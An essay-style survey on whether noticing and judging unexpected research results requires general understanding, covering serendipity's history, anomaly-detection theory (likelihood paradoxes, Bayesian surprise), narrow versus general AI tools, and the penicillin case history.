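# Serendipity and anomaly recognition in research: does noticing the unexpected require general understanding?

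## What serendipity in research is, and why it matters for narrow AI

Serendipity in research means finding something valuable that one was not looking for, through both accident and the ability to see what the accident meant. The standard examples are penicillin and the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Social scientists have written about such discoveries since the 1940s, partly because they bear on whether governments should aim research money at chosen targets. The subject has lately entered arguments about artificial intelligence. Software now plans and scores many experiments, often against a single number, and a result unrelated to that number may go unnoticed. People disagree about whether software could recognize such a result and how much it would have to know about the world to do so.

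### Walpole's word

Horace Walpole, an English writer and politician, coined "serendipity" on 28 January 1754 in a letter to his friend Horace Mann. He had found what he took to be a trace of a marriage between the Capello and Medici families in an old book of Venetian arms, and he wanted a name for that sort of find. He took it from a fairy tale about three princes of Serendip, an old name for Sri Lanka, who kept discovering, "by accidents and sagacity", things they had not set out to learn. In the letter, reprinted in Word Histories' *How Horace Walpole coined 'serendipity'* (2017), Walpole gives the example of a prince who worked out that a mule blind in the right eye had come down the road, because the grass had been eaten only on the left side, where it was worse. Any traveller could have seen the grass, but reaching that conclusion required knowing how mules graze and how a blind eye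 would affect their grazing.

*The Invention of Serendipity* (The Paris Review, 2016) dates the adjective "serendipitous" to 1943. By then scientists were already using the noun, and some insisted that apparent accidents were really the result of expertise. But according to an American Scientist article on the word's history, Walpole's original definition already combined accident and expertise.

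Walpole also ruled out anything the finder was already seeking. Later writers often dropped this condition. An 1877 Dundee newspaper, for example, described the man with serendipity as one who picks up the nearest book and finds the reference he needs in it, which is only luck in a search. Charles Goodyear's discovery of vulcanized rubber is harder to classify. Goodyear had spent about a decade looking for a way to make rubber withstand temperature changes when a mixture of rubber and sulphur accidentally touched a hot stove. The chemist Royston Roberts later called this "pseudoserendipity". Copeland (2017), in *On Serendipity in Science*, would still count it as serendipity, because Goodyear was not testing any idea about heat when the accident happened. The sociologist Robert Merton, who brought the word into the social sciences, also thought Walpole's condition was too restrictive, as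 Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, found in Merton's archive.

This condition matters in practice for software. A program searching for tougher rubber would score Goodyear's accident as a success because it measures toughness. Yaqub places a different case under Walpole's stricter sense. In 1943 an explosion exposed soldiers to mustard gas. Investigators trying to find out whether an enemy had bombed the soldiers found that their white blood cell counts were dropping. Someone saw that the gas or its derivatives might treat cancers in which the body makes too many white cells, and modern chemotherapy grew from that idea. No measure of success in a bombing inquiry would have registered this discovery. The argument over narrow AI is about discoveries of this second kind.

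### Outliers, anomalies and significant anomalies

Suppose a student grows yeast in a plastic plate with 96 small wells, and a machine estimates growth by measuring how cloudy each well becomes. Most wells read about 1.0, but one reads 1.4. That reading is an outlier, meaning it is improbable under some statistical model of the data, whether or not it matters. Someone who fills enough plates will see a few such readings by chance.

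Now suppose that one well, which the student left without yeast as a control, reads 1.0. That reading is as ordinary as any on the plate, so a program that has only the readings has no reason to flag it. But a well without yeast should stay clear, so the reading is an anomaly, meaning an observation that conflicts with what a person, theory or model expects. The most likely explanation is a splash from the next well. If the student repeats the work with fresh materials, however, and the cloudiness returns and proves to come from an unknown microbe that survives the laboratory's sterilizer, then the reading was a significant anomaly, meaning one that is not an error and whose explanation would change what people know or can do.

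Specialists do not use these words consistently. *Outlier* and *anomaly* are often interchangeable, as the *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023) observes, and older textbooks almost always use "outlier". *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) defines an anomaly as a data point in a region that has low probability under the distribution of normal behaviour, which makes it an outlier in the sense above. Astronomers who search through millions of objects have needed the distinction more. In *SNAD* (2026), by an astronomy team of that name, an outlier is whatever the algorithm scores as unusual, and an anomaly is an object of scientific interest to researchers. Many outliers are not anomalies in this sense. In one of the team's examples, the software picked out an object in a catalogue of supernovae, or exploding stars, that looked unusual because it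 was actually a binary microlensing event, in which the gravity of a pair of bodies briefly magnifies the light of a star behind them.

Merton's 1948 definition of serendipity contains a similar distinction, since an observation can be anomalous without being strategic. He wrote of an "unanticipated, anomalous and strategic datum" that becomes the occasion for developing a new theory or extending an old one.

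### From the odd result to the discovery

An accident becomes a discovery in four steps: someone notices a deviation, rules out error, judges the deviation's significance, and pursues it. Ross, Copeland and Firestein (2024), in *Serendipity in Scientific Research*, use a similar scheme with three parts: the accidental observation, recognition that it is noteworthy, and a person with the expertise and networks to make the most of it. Ruling out error deserves its own step because it requires different resources from the others. The student with the cloudy well needs only an expectation of how it should look to notice the deviation. Ruling out a splash takes a clean pipette and another day's work. Judging the significance of a microbe that survives sterilizing requires knowing what sterilizers are supposed to kill and who relies on them, and pursuing it takes money and a supervisor's consent.

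A researcher can notice an anomaly, think it worth investigating, and still miss the discovery. Copeland retells a case that the sociologists Bernard Barber and Renée Fox published in 1958. Two scientists separately noticed that their laboratory rabbits' ears had gone strangely floppy, and both thought this deserved a closer look. Only one of them followed it far enough to discover what the enzyme papain does to ear cartilage. Barber and Fox describe several obstacles, including a shortage of rabbits and fixed ideas about cartilage. Philosophers of science use the term "pursuitworthiness" for whether an idea deserves further work, and *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (2026) takes up the question for machine learning.

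The steps need not follow in strict order. Researchers often return to an observation several times before they see its worth, and Copeland argues that nobody can call an event serendipitous until it has led to a valuable outcome. People therefore tell stories of serendipity only when they end well, a "publication bias" that Ross and colleagues warn about. Nobody knows how many significant anomalies researchers have discarded, in laboratories with or without AI.

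### Narrow predictors, anomaly detectors and general models

A narrow predictor is a model that learns from one kind of data to predict one kind of output, such as the yield of a reaction or the type of a galaxy. The best-known example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from the sequence of its building blocks. *Automating Pursuitworthiness* counts it among the major successes of machine learning in science, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry recognized it. If a protein also happened to be a useful glue, AlphaFold's output would not include that information.

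An anomaly detector is a program that ranks observations by how unusual they are, usually for people to inspect. *Anomaly detection in the Zwicky Transient Facility DR3* (2020), a search through the brightness records of a large sky survey, compares such programs to recommendation systems. The program does a first triage, and a human expert then checks each candidate against the literature, catalogues, theoretical models and, when possible, new observations. Of the four steps, the program does the noticing and the expert does most of the others.

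General models, mainly large language models, learn from many fields and can attempt tasks they weren't specifically trained for. Their advocates hope that they contain a world model, an internal representation of how things work that supports predictions beyond the quantities the system was trained to predict. A narrow predictor might have a small world model of its own subject. General understanding is a world model that covers many fields, which lets the system connect a result in one field with facts or needs in another. Training on a great deal of text does not guarantee this ability, so whether a particular general model has it needs to be tested.

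### The case for narrow tools and the objection from serendipity

Some people want the benefits of AI without general AI. In the essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes closing the "gates" to smarter-than-human, autonomous, general-purpose systems and building trustworthy tools instead. He thinks the danger lies in combining high autonomy, generality and capability. In the ninth chapter, *Engineering the future*, he argues that such tools can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants". Better nuclear physics, for example, doesn't require an AI nuclear physicist, because human ones already exist and can use the tools. He notes that AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's general language model of 2023. He grants that cures for disease would take longer to arrive and considers this a real drawback.

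Aguirre's category of "Tool AI" includes general systems that only answer questions, general systems at human level, and composites of several limited parts under human control, as well as narrow predictors. An objection to a world where the only AI systems are narrow ones like AlphaFold therefore applies only partly to his proposal.

Others favour specialization for reasons mostly unrelated to danger. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) recommends societies of domain-specific systems as a more attainable and sustainable way to get the benefits people expect from general AI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that specialization improves performance. A protein-folding system still benefits from working only on proteins, it argues, even though engineers may need to know less and less about proteins to build one.

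One objection to narrow AI tools is that they would miss serendipitous discoveries. A 2026 blog post, *What would it take for AI to discover penicillin*, illustrates this with a thought experiment. An automated laboratory inserts engineered DNA into bacteria and adjusts the DNA after each run to raise the yield of a chemical. One design happens to code for a powerful new antibiotic. The antibiotic kills the bacteria, so the yield is 0%, and the algorithm learns to avoid similar designs, as it should if its only goal is yield. *Operationalizing Serendipity* (2025) raises the same worry from within the field of laboratory automation, warning that experiments optimized for efficiency "can easily miss important discoveries", and presents a multi-agent AI system for microscopy as a first remedy.

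The thought experiment cannot show how often such losses occur, but it helps locate the difficulty. The failure to notice looks easy to fix. A sensor that tracks the mass of living bacteria, together with an anomaly detector, would flag a culture that had died, and the post suggests a system that predicts each outcome and investigates when the prediction fails badly. Repeating the run would help distinguish an antibiotic from a broken incubator. The system would still have to recognize that a substance that ruins this experiment might be valuable in a hospital, and the yield data contain nothing about hospitals. In the post's second example, the accidental product is a remarkable optical marker, but the laboratory lacks the right camera. No data would record it, so a general model reading the same files would miss it too.

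### Three positions

One answer is that recognizing the unexpected requires general understanding, because a result's significance often lies in its relation to something outside the task, and a system that represents only the task cannot make that connection. *What Gets Lost When Science Is Optimised*, an opinion piece on Springer Nature Communities, adds that automated systems register surprise only where someone has encoded it as a metric, while people supply new concepts when the old ones fail.

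Defenders of narrow tools can accept that broad knowledge is necessary and reply that human specialists already have it. On this view, an anomaly detector only has to select the right few candidates and show them to the right specialist, as in the Zwicky search, and no machine has to work out why they matter.

A third camp thinks accidental discovery is overrated. *Predictable serendipity* (2026), a study of more than 750 major discoveries, found that about one in six involved a reported serendipitous moment. It traces these discoveries mostly to the first use of a powerful new instrument, with which other researchers could have found the same thing. If that is right, building new instruments and searching systematically with them could produce many of the discoveries that people credit to luck.

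### What each kind of evidence can test

Theory can show what a measure of unusualness leaves out, and therefore how much more it takes to judge a result's significance than to notice it. Case histories follow a discovery through all four steps and show what the discoverer knew at each, but they are drawn from successes. Field studies of working laboratories also include unexpected results that led nowhere, so they are better evidence of how researchers rule out error and choose what to pursue. Counts over many discoveries can show how much discovery depends on accident. Experiments on people mainly test noticing, since the experimenter plants the oddity and knows it is there.

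The record of anomaly detectors shows how well machines notice the unexpected, and the work specialists do on the output indicates how much of the other three steps people still do. In controlled tests of AI models, an experimenter can plant a surprise and measure noticing and pursuing separately, by checking whether the model reports the surprise and whether it then changes what it does. General AI systems working on real data provide the most direct evidence on whether a machine can judge significance and carry a surprising result through to a finding, but it is hard to tell how much the people around the system contributed.

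## Theory: why an unusual result is not yet a significant one

The argument for breadth is that a system which represents only its task cannot recognize value outside that task. This may be right, but it covers several abilities at once. A system might notice a strange result, and even establish that it is real, without any information about what the result is good for. The thought experiment about an automated laboratory gives a way to check this numerically.

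### A dead culture in an automated laboratory

In the thought experiment, a laboratory puts plasmids, which are small rings of DNA, into bacteria. One plasmid codes for an antibiotic, but the software records only its yield, which is zero. A plasmid that did nothing would also have a yield of zero, so no analysis of the yield column could tell the two apart.

Now add a sensor for biomass, the mass of living bacteria. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that 40 runs end with a dead culture. In 38 of them something went wrong, such as a failed heater, and in the other 2 the plasmid really is toxic. A real toxic effect kills the culture again on repetition with probability 0.95, while a malfunction recurs with probability 0.05. Before any repeat, the probability that a given dead culture reflects a real effect is 2/40, or 5%. If the culture dies again, Bayes' theorem gives

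(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.50.

A second death on repetition raises the probability to 95%, and a third to 99.7%, because each repeated death multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Repeating all 40 runs leaves about 4 cultures that die again, half of them real cases. Repeating those 4 leaves about 2, which are nearly always the real ones. The laboratory has ruled out error with only about 44 extra runs and a fixed rule that requires no biology beyond the fact that living cells have mass.

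The calculation is reliable only if the figure of 0.05 is accurate. If malfunctions recurred half the time, two repeats would raise the probability from 5% to only 16%, and it would take ten to pass 95%. If a bad batch of nutrient had killed the cultures, repeats with the same batch would not reveal the fault. Someone has to think of changing the batch or the incubator, which takes knowledge of laboratories, but that is still knowledge of one field.

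Judging whether a result is significant is different from noticing that it is unusual. Suppose that one of the two toxic plasmids makes the antibiotic and the other forces the cell to produce so much protein that it starves. Both kill the culture 95% of the time, so repeating the experiment cannot distinguish them. To find the valuable one, someone must ask whether the substance kills other bacteria from outside the cell, whether it spares human cells, and whether it works where existing drugs fail. The loop of designing, growing and measuring does not lead to those questions, because nothing in it represents killing bacteria as useful.

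### Improbability depends on the description

The biomass sensor helped because somebody chose to measure biomass. A more general detector would flag anything unusual without being told what to look for. The standard way to build one is to estimate a probability distribution p from past data and give each new observation x the anomaly score −log p(x), so improbable observations score high. For a measurement on a continuous scale, p(x) is a density, or probability per unit of the scale, which creates a problem for this score.

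A laboratory can record bacterial growth as the doubling time in minutes or the number of doublings per hour. Each figure can be calculated from the other, so they contain the same information.

| | Culture A | Culture B |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Density on the doubling-time scale | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| Anomaly score from doubling time | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| Growth rate | 3 doublings per hour | 1 doubling per hour |
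| Density on the growth-rate scale | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Anomaly score from growth rate | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Culture B is more unusual when measured by doubling time, but culture A is more unusual when measured by growth rate. A density on one scale x converts to a density on another scale z by p(z) = p(x) / |dz/dx|, where |dz/dx| is how much the conversion stretches the scale at that point. Here x is the doubling time and z = 60/x is the growth rate. This conversion squeezes the long doubling times into a short stretch of the growth-rate scale, which raises the density there. Changing minutes to seconds would not change the ranking, because it would stretch every part of the scale equally.

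*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) proves that this freedom is nearly unlimited for continuous data. For almost any continuous set of scores for the data points, even one that reverses the original ranking, there is a reversible way to redescribe the data so that the densities equal those scores. The construction stretches one coordinate at each point by the ratio of the actual density to the wanted one. A simpler redescription replaces each doubling time with its percentile rank. All ranks are equally dense, so no culture is an outlier any more. These results hold even when the model has learned the true distribution perfectly, so more data would not help.

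Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely choose features that hide anomalies, but ordinary choices about how to describe data can also affect what counts as anomalous. In particle physics, *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) used a benchmark dataset for collider searches to show that the same event can count as anomalous or not depending on the coordinates.

One remedy is to score each observation by dividing its density under the normal distribution by its density under a second, background distribution. The stretching factor then appears in both densities and cancels. But someone has to supply the background distribution, which amounts to a guess about what anomalies would look like, so even noticing an anomaly requires prior knowledge. In the example, that knowledge is about how bacteria grow, which a microbiologist has and can build into the detector. This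 part of the theory therefore supports the need for expertise in the field, but it is little evidence for or against a need for breadth.

### When unfamiliar pictures look probable

Improbability scores also go wrong on real data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the model Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow is a normalizing flow, a network that turns images into simple random noise through reversible steps and can therefore calculate an exact density for any image. The researchers then tested it on photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. They expected low densities, since the model had not been trained on house numbers.

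They found the opposite. They report the score in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the 3,072 colour values in an image, so lower means more probable. New animal and vehicle photographs averaged 3.464, and the house numbers averaged 2.389. Over a whole image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, with the unfamiliar pictures being more probable. Two other types of image model showed the same effect, and a Glow model trained on pictures of clothing gave higher densities to handwritten digits. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to animals and vehicles.

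*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reviews several explanations that researchers have proposed. One is that the point of highest density can be untypical. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, yet it turns up only about once in 38,000 attempts and would surprise anyone who saw it. Other researchers blame errors in the fitted models, and others argue that the densities mostly reflect low-level features that many kinds of picture share.

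Another explanation concerns how varied the two sets of images are. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an identity that other researchers had used to analyse the problem. Let P be the distribution of familiar images and Q that of unfamiliar ones. Then

average log-likelihood under P − average log-likelihood under Q = KL(Q‖model) − KL(P‖model) + H(Q) − H(P).

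H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. If the unfamiliar images are much less varied than the familiar ones, H(Q) − H(P) is negative and can make the whole expression negative, even when the model fits the familiar images well. Pictures of house numbers are simple, and when Kim and Yoon raised their entropy by adding a little random noise, the model's densities separated the two sets almost perfectly.

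Their practical method adds more noise to an image the less that image resembles the training set, then measures the density. They scored it by the probability that a familiar image receives a higher likelihood than an unfamiliar one, so guessing would score 0.5. For animals and vehicles against house numbers, the score rose from 0.026 to 0.992. But the method judges resemblance with a separate network that had already been trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, and resemblance alone, without the density model, scored 0.995. The method also worked when it discarded the test image and gave the density model only noise of the right strength. The density model did help in a test with a deliberately weak measure of resemblance, but in the main experiment nearly all of the performance came from the more broadly trained network.

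A related weakness is that a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs might confidently label an aeroplane as one of them, because its training doesn't require it to learn what makes aeroplanes different. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this their central argument in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. In one experiment, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard test of how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images scored 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the training hadn't required features that separate dogs from cats. Larger models with broader training did better, but the largest one they tried, trained on internet-scale data, still had an error of more than 5% on a hard test because its features for some new images matched those for familiar ones.

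These findings support the argument for breadth at a step where its critics might not expect it, since a narrow model can fail to notice something that any person would see at once. But the findings come mostly from images, and much laboratory data consists of tables of readings. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested 47 tabular datasets and found that a plain likelihood score had the best average performance of the 14 methods they compared, at 0.858. They attribute this to tabular data having fewer dimensions, usually under 100, and weaker correlations between columns. The "rarely" in the title depends partly on their definition, which counts a failure only if most other detectors do clearly better on the same data. On one dataset the likelihood score did worse than guessing but did not count as a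 failure, because most of the other detectors failed too. For temperatures, yields and biomass, a narrow detector is still a reasonable way to notice that something is odd.

### Surprise as a change of belief

An observation can be very improbable without being informative. If each pixel on a 640 by 480 television screen is black or white at random, every frame of static is one of 2^307,200 equally likely patterns, and so is extraordinarily improbable. But a viewer who knows the aerial is broken learns nothing from the next frame.

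A measure based on beliefs fits this case better. An observer begins with a set of hypotheses M about the world and a degree of belief in each, called the prior. After seeing data D, the observer updates these by Bayes' theorem to a new set of beliefs, the posterior. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, define the surprise in D as the divergence between the two:

S(D) = KL(posterior‖prior) = Σ P(M|D) log [P(M|D) / P(M)],

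where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. If the data leave every belief where it was, the surprise is zero, however rare the data are.

Suppose the viewer thinks there is a 1% chance of finding static when switching on the television. The first frame makes the viewer certain of it, so the surprise is log₂(1/0.01), or 6.6 bits. Later frames don't change the viewer's beliefs, so their surprise is zero, even though each frame's improbability score is still 307,200 bits. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* (Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues, 2016) works through this example and quotes Itti and Baldi's description of static as "in the long term the most boring of all television programs".

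An observation can also be a strong outlier yet carry almost no surprise from the start. If an observer has only two hypotheses and the data are equally improbable under both, the data favor neither. *Novelty or Surprise?* discusses this case and questions whether Itti and Baldi's definition is the only or best Bayesian account of surprise. Their definition does avoid the problem of the two growth scales, because redescribing the data multiplies their density under every hypothesis by the same factor, which cancels in Bayes' theorem.

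For the dead cultures, surprise defined this way is a good measure of progress in ruling out error. When the first repeat moves the probability of a real effect from 5% to 50%, the surprise is 1.20 bits. The second repeat moves it from 50% to 95%, a surprise of 0.71 bits, and the third adds only 0.06 bits. Each repeat gives the same sensor reading but changes beliefs less than the one before.

Bayesian surprise is a poor measure of significance because it depends on which hypotheses the observer holds. The observer in this calculation has only two, "toxic" and "malfunction". The antibiotic and the plasmid that starves its host produce identical surprise, since neither hypothesis concerns medicine. Zarcone and colleagues make the same point with television channels. Someone who speaks no English and does not know the English-language channels will file both CNN and the BBC under "channels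 I don't understand", so finding one rather than the other hardly changes that person's beliefs. Bayesian surprise therefore doesn't settle how broad the observer's hypotheses need to be.

The other reason is that a large change of belief may concern something trivial. A technician who was certain that the blue rack held last week's samples will be very surprised to find this week's there, even though the discovery is trivial. To rank surprises by importance, a system also needs a representation of what people want or what a theory rules out. A general language model might supply both the hypotheses and the judgments of importance. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) uses one as the observer whose beliefs change.

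### What expectations reveal and hide

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists, too, need expectations in order to be surprised. He used "paradigm" to mean the theories, methods and model solutions that a field's members share, and wrote that "anomaly appears only against the background provided by the paradigm". The more precise the paradigm, the more easily scientists can tell that something has gone wrong.

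Mercury's orbit is a good example. The point where the planet comes closest to the sun shifts slowly over time, and the pull of the other planets explains most of the shift. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found a small remainder, which astronomers now put at about 43 seconds of arc per century, a little over a hundredth of a degree. Noticing this remainder required calculating the orbit very precisely, which someone with wide general knowledge but no celestial mechanics could not have done.

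Kuhn's claim favours deep, narrow expertise for noticing anomalies, and it also favours narrow predictive models. A run that falls 10 percentage points short of its predicted yield stands out if the prediction came from a specialized model that is accurate to within 2 points, but looks ordinary if it came from a general model that is usually wrong by 15. A laboratory that replaced its precise, narrow models with a less precise general one could therefore become worse at spotting anomalies.

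The claim settles less about judging significance. Le Verrier had predicted Neptune's position from oddities in the orbit of Uranus, and he proposed another unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but that planet did not exist. Einstein showed in 1915 that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, accounted for the unexplained part of Mercury's motion. The significance of Mercury's orbit lay within the study of gravity, so a specialist could in principle have recognized it, although Le Verrier, a leading specialist, did not. The significance of the antibiotic, however, lies outside the study of yields. A discovery requires more breadth when its value lies further from the work that produced it.

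Expectations can also make researchers miss things. Kuhn thought that scientists' training narrows what they see and makes them slow to accept novelties. Researchers have recently used a dataset whose plotted points form a gorilla to argue over whether a hypothesis helps or blinds an analyst. A similar problem arises in machine learning. A physicist may build a known symmetry of nature into a model so that it learns from fewer examples. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) point out in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* that a model that strictly enforces the symmetry cannot discover a violation of it. They add that some such assumption is unavoidable, since no learning algorithm performs well on every possible problem. General models need assumptions too, although their breadth gives them more expectations to compare a result with.

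### More sensors, curiosity and human judges

The simplest reply from defenders of narrow tools is to measure more. A biomass sensor made the antibiotic visible, and cameras or chemical sensors could reveal other accidental products. This works only for what the sensors can record. As Grosso and colleagues stress for physics, larger models cannot recover information that a detector never captured. Nor can they detect an optical marker in a laboratory without the right camera. When the data are missing, a general model has no advantage over a narrow one, except perhaps in suggesting which instrument to buy.

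More measurements also mean more false alarms. Suppose a laboratory takes 100 independent readings per run, and each has a 1% chance of crossing its alarm threshold by luck. Then 63% of ordinary runs will raise at least one alarm. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. They correct for the effect when they calculate how convincing an excess is, or they test the suspected excess on fresh data. Stricter thresholds would reduce false alarms but also hide weaker real effects. Repeating a laboratory measurement serves the same purpose as testing on fresh data, so each extra sensor adds to the work of ruling out error.

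Another reply is to reward the system for results it failed to predict. In curiosity-driven learning, the algorithm predicts the outcome of each experiment and receives a reward that grows with its error. It would predict living bacteria, record dead ones, and return to that plasmid even though the yield was zero.

Television static is a known trap for a program rewarded for its prediction errors, because the program keeps making errors and earning rewards. A flickering sensor could trap it in the same way. The usual fix is to reward the program for what it learns instead of how wrong it was. Le Lan and Dinh mention methods of this kind, which estimate the information a program gains by exploring and do not depend on how the data are described.

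That repair has the same limits as Bayesian surprise. By the third repeat of the dead culture, the program has almost nothing left to learn about whether the plasmid is toxic, so the reward is nearly gone just as the finding becomes secure enough to be useful. The program might go on to study how the plasmid kills, if its model includes mechanisms, but it could get as much reward from studying the starved bacteria. Curiosity is enough for noticing an anomaly and for much of the work of ruling out error, and it provides some of the persistence needed to pursue a finding, but it does not rank findings by their value.

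People could write that ranking in advance. A rule that sent anything confirmed to kill bacteria to an antibiotic screen would have caught the case in the thought experiment, but whoever wrote the rule must already have thought of antibiotics. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize keyboards and porcupines, and gave it an extra category for everything else, using cups and skyscrapers as examples. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra category, since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This suggests that rules written in advance are more likely to catch surprises that resemble the ones their writers imagined.

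The remaining reply is to let people judge significance. In the worked example, 40 dead cultures reduce to about 2 confirmed cases. A microbiologist could look at both in a morning, and almost any would think of antibiotics. For this to work, the detector must report more than a score. Grosso and colleagues make this point about collider searches. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce the observed excess, but physicists also need to know what makes the flagged events unusual before they can tell new physics from a faulty particle detector. The microbiologist would likewise need information such as a note that biomass fell to zero in three runs with the same DNA sequence, not just an anomaly score of 9.7.

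According to this reply, recognizing significance takes broad knowledge, but the machine doesn't need to have it. The theory doesn't refute this, but the reply has a practical weakness, since specialists have limited time and a candidate may reach one who works in the wrong field. If the toxic protein were also a remarkable glue, the microbiologist would probably miss that.

### Breadth without agency

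A machine with broad knowledge could help judge whether an unusual result is significant without being an autonomous scientist. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own. It would have a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions, with explicit uncertainty. This system would fit Aguirre's category of tools, which includes general systems that only answer questions. A person can therefore accept the argument for broad knowledge and still oppose building general agents.

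Whether this would be enough for serendipity depends on which of the four steps require action. Noticing requires none once the sensors are in place. Ruling out error requires running the culture again, but a fixed rule to repeat every dead culture twice would be enough. Changing the nutrient batch takes more thought, and a technician could do it on the system's advice.

Judging significance mostly means answering a question, such as what a protein that kills these bacteria might be good for. But a system of this kind answers only the questions it is given, and nobody thinks to ask about a result that nobody expected. A laboratory could get around this by asking the system the same open question about every confirmed anomaly, of which the worked example has only two. The system would need to represent what people want, since "useful" means useful to someone, but it would not need to want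 those things itself.

However, the steps overlap. A good answer about the protein would depend on whether it kills other species and spares human cells. Finding out takes new experiments, and each result would change the next question. Scientist AI could identify the most informative test and leave a person to approve and arrange it. An autonomous agent could go through the same cycle without waiting for approval, which would matter most in a laboratory that produces anomalies faster than people can read about them.

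Pursuit is the step that clearly needs an agent. Turning a toxic protein into a drug takes years, and someone has to persist despite discouraging results and fund the work with money that could have gone to the original project. That agent can be a person or a company, as it has been for every antibiotic in use.

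## Case histories: what the discoverers knew and what they missed

If the theory is right, noticing and checking an odd result takes knowledge of one field, but judging its significance takes broader knowledge the further its value lies from the original work. Well-documented discoveries let us compare this with what people knew. In the four cases here, specialists supplied most of the knowledge, but one specialist seldom supplied it alone.

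### Penicillin

*On the Antibacterial Action of Cultures of a Penicillium* (Fleming, 1929), the first published account of penicillin, describes the discovery in three sentences. Fleming had set aside some plates of staphylococci, bacteria that often infect wounds. He opened the plates from time to time to examine them, which let in microbes from the air. Around one large colony of mould, the bacterial colonies had turned transparent and seemed to be dissolving.

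Other bacteriologists could not reproduce this, and *The Penicillin Myth* (Blake, 2025) describes several failed attempts. In 1944 Margaret Jennings spread purified penicillin over full-grown colonies and saw no change, and in 1965 W. D. Foster dropped penicillin crystals directly onto colonies with the same result. Penicillin blocks the enzymes that a growing bacterium uses to rebuild its cell wall, which weakens until the cell bursts. But a colony large enough to see consists mostly of cells that have stopped growing, and penicillin hardly affects those. The experiment works easily if the mould grows before the bacteria are added, but no bacteriologist would knowingly spread bacteria on a mouldy plate.

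Ronald Hare, who had worked in Fleming's department, proposed a solution in 1970. He supposed that the mould and the bacteria reached the plate at about the same time and Fleming did not put the plate in an incubator. Staphylococci grow best at body temperature and very slowly in the cold, but the mould tolerates a cool room. Hare tried this and had a near copy of Fleming's photograph within five days. The method worked reliably as long as the temperature stayed below 20 °C for four or five days. Weather records showed that a heatwave in London ended on 27 July 1928, and that over the next nine days, while Fleming was on holiday, the temperature rose above 20 °C only twice.

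The physiologist Robert Root-Bernstein offered a rival account in 1989. Fleming supposedly discovered penicillin on 3 September, but the first entry about it in his notebook dates from 30 October. The entry describes a planned experiment in which he grew the mould first and then added several kinds of bacteria. Root-Bernstein suggests that Fleming was testing the mould as a possible source of lysozyme, an enzyme in tears and egg white that breaks down some bacteria. In this account, Fleming was surprised when the mould also stopped staphylococci that lysozyme does not harm, and he later prepared the plate in the famous photograph as an illustration.

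Blake prefers Root-Bernstein's account because it needs less luck. The science writer Saloni Dattani, who read Hare's notes and letters in the Wellcome Library, sides with Hare in her column *The trouble with serendipity* (Dattani, 2026). The gap in the notebook doesn't settle which account is right, since Hare remembered Fleming as caring more about doing experiments than about recording them.

Fleming had the same preparation in both accounts. He had already discovered lysozyme, and between 1922 and 1928 his team looked for more of it in fish eggs, snail slime, flowers and the tears of some fifty species at London Zoo. He had probably spent as much time as anyone looking at plates for signs of dissolving bacteria. Cafini and Alou (2006), in *30 de octubre de 1928, una fecha clave en el diario*, note that he sent the penicillin paper to a journal that suited his earlier lysozyme papers,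 because all of them concerned the search for antibacterial substances. He therefore had deep knowledge of a small subject. Penicillin is also a poor comparison for the automated laboratory that discards an antibiotic, because Fleming's laboratory was already looking for substances that killed bacteria.

Expertise in bacteriology alone was not enough. Hare recalled that he and his colleagues "merely glanced at" the plate and forgot it, because their own research seemed more important. They had much the same training as Fleming but had not spent six years on lysozyme, as he had. If Root-Bernstein is right, the plate they saw may not have had a clear ring around the mould, which would help explain their lack of interest. Fleming was also not the first to notice the effect. According to the article *History of penicillin*, Joseph Lister found in 1871 that bacteria did not grow in urine samples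 contaminated with mould, and William Roberts observed something similar with a *Penicillium* in 1874.

Fleming was thorough in ruling out error. He tested several other moulds, including eight strains of *Penicillium*, and found that only one, which looked exactly like the original mould, produced the substance. He then tested how the substance responded to heat, filtering and storage, and which bacteria it stopped.

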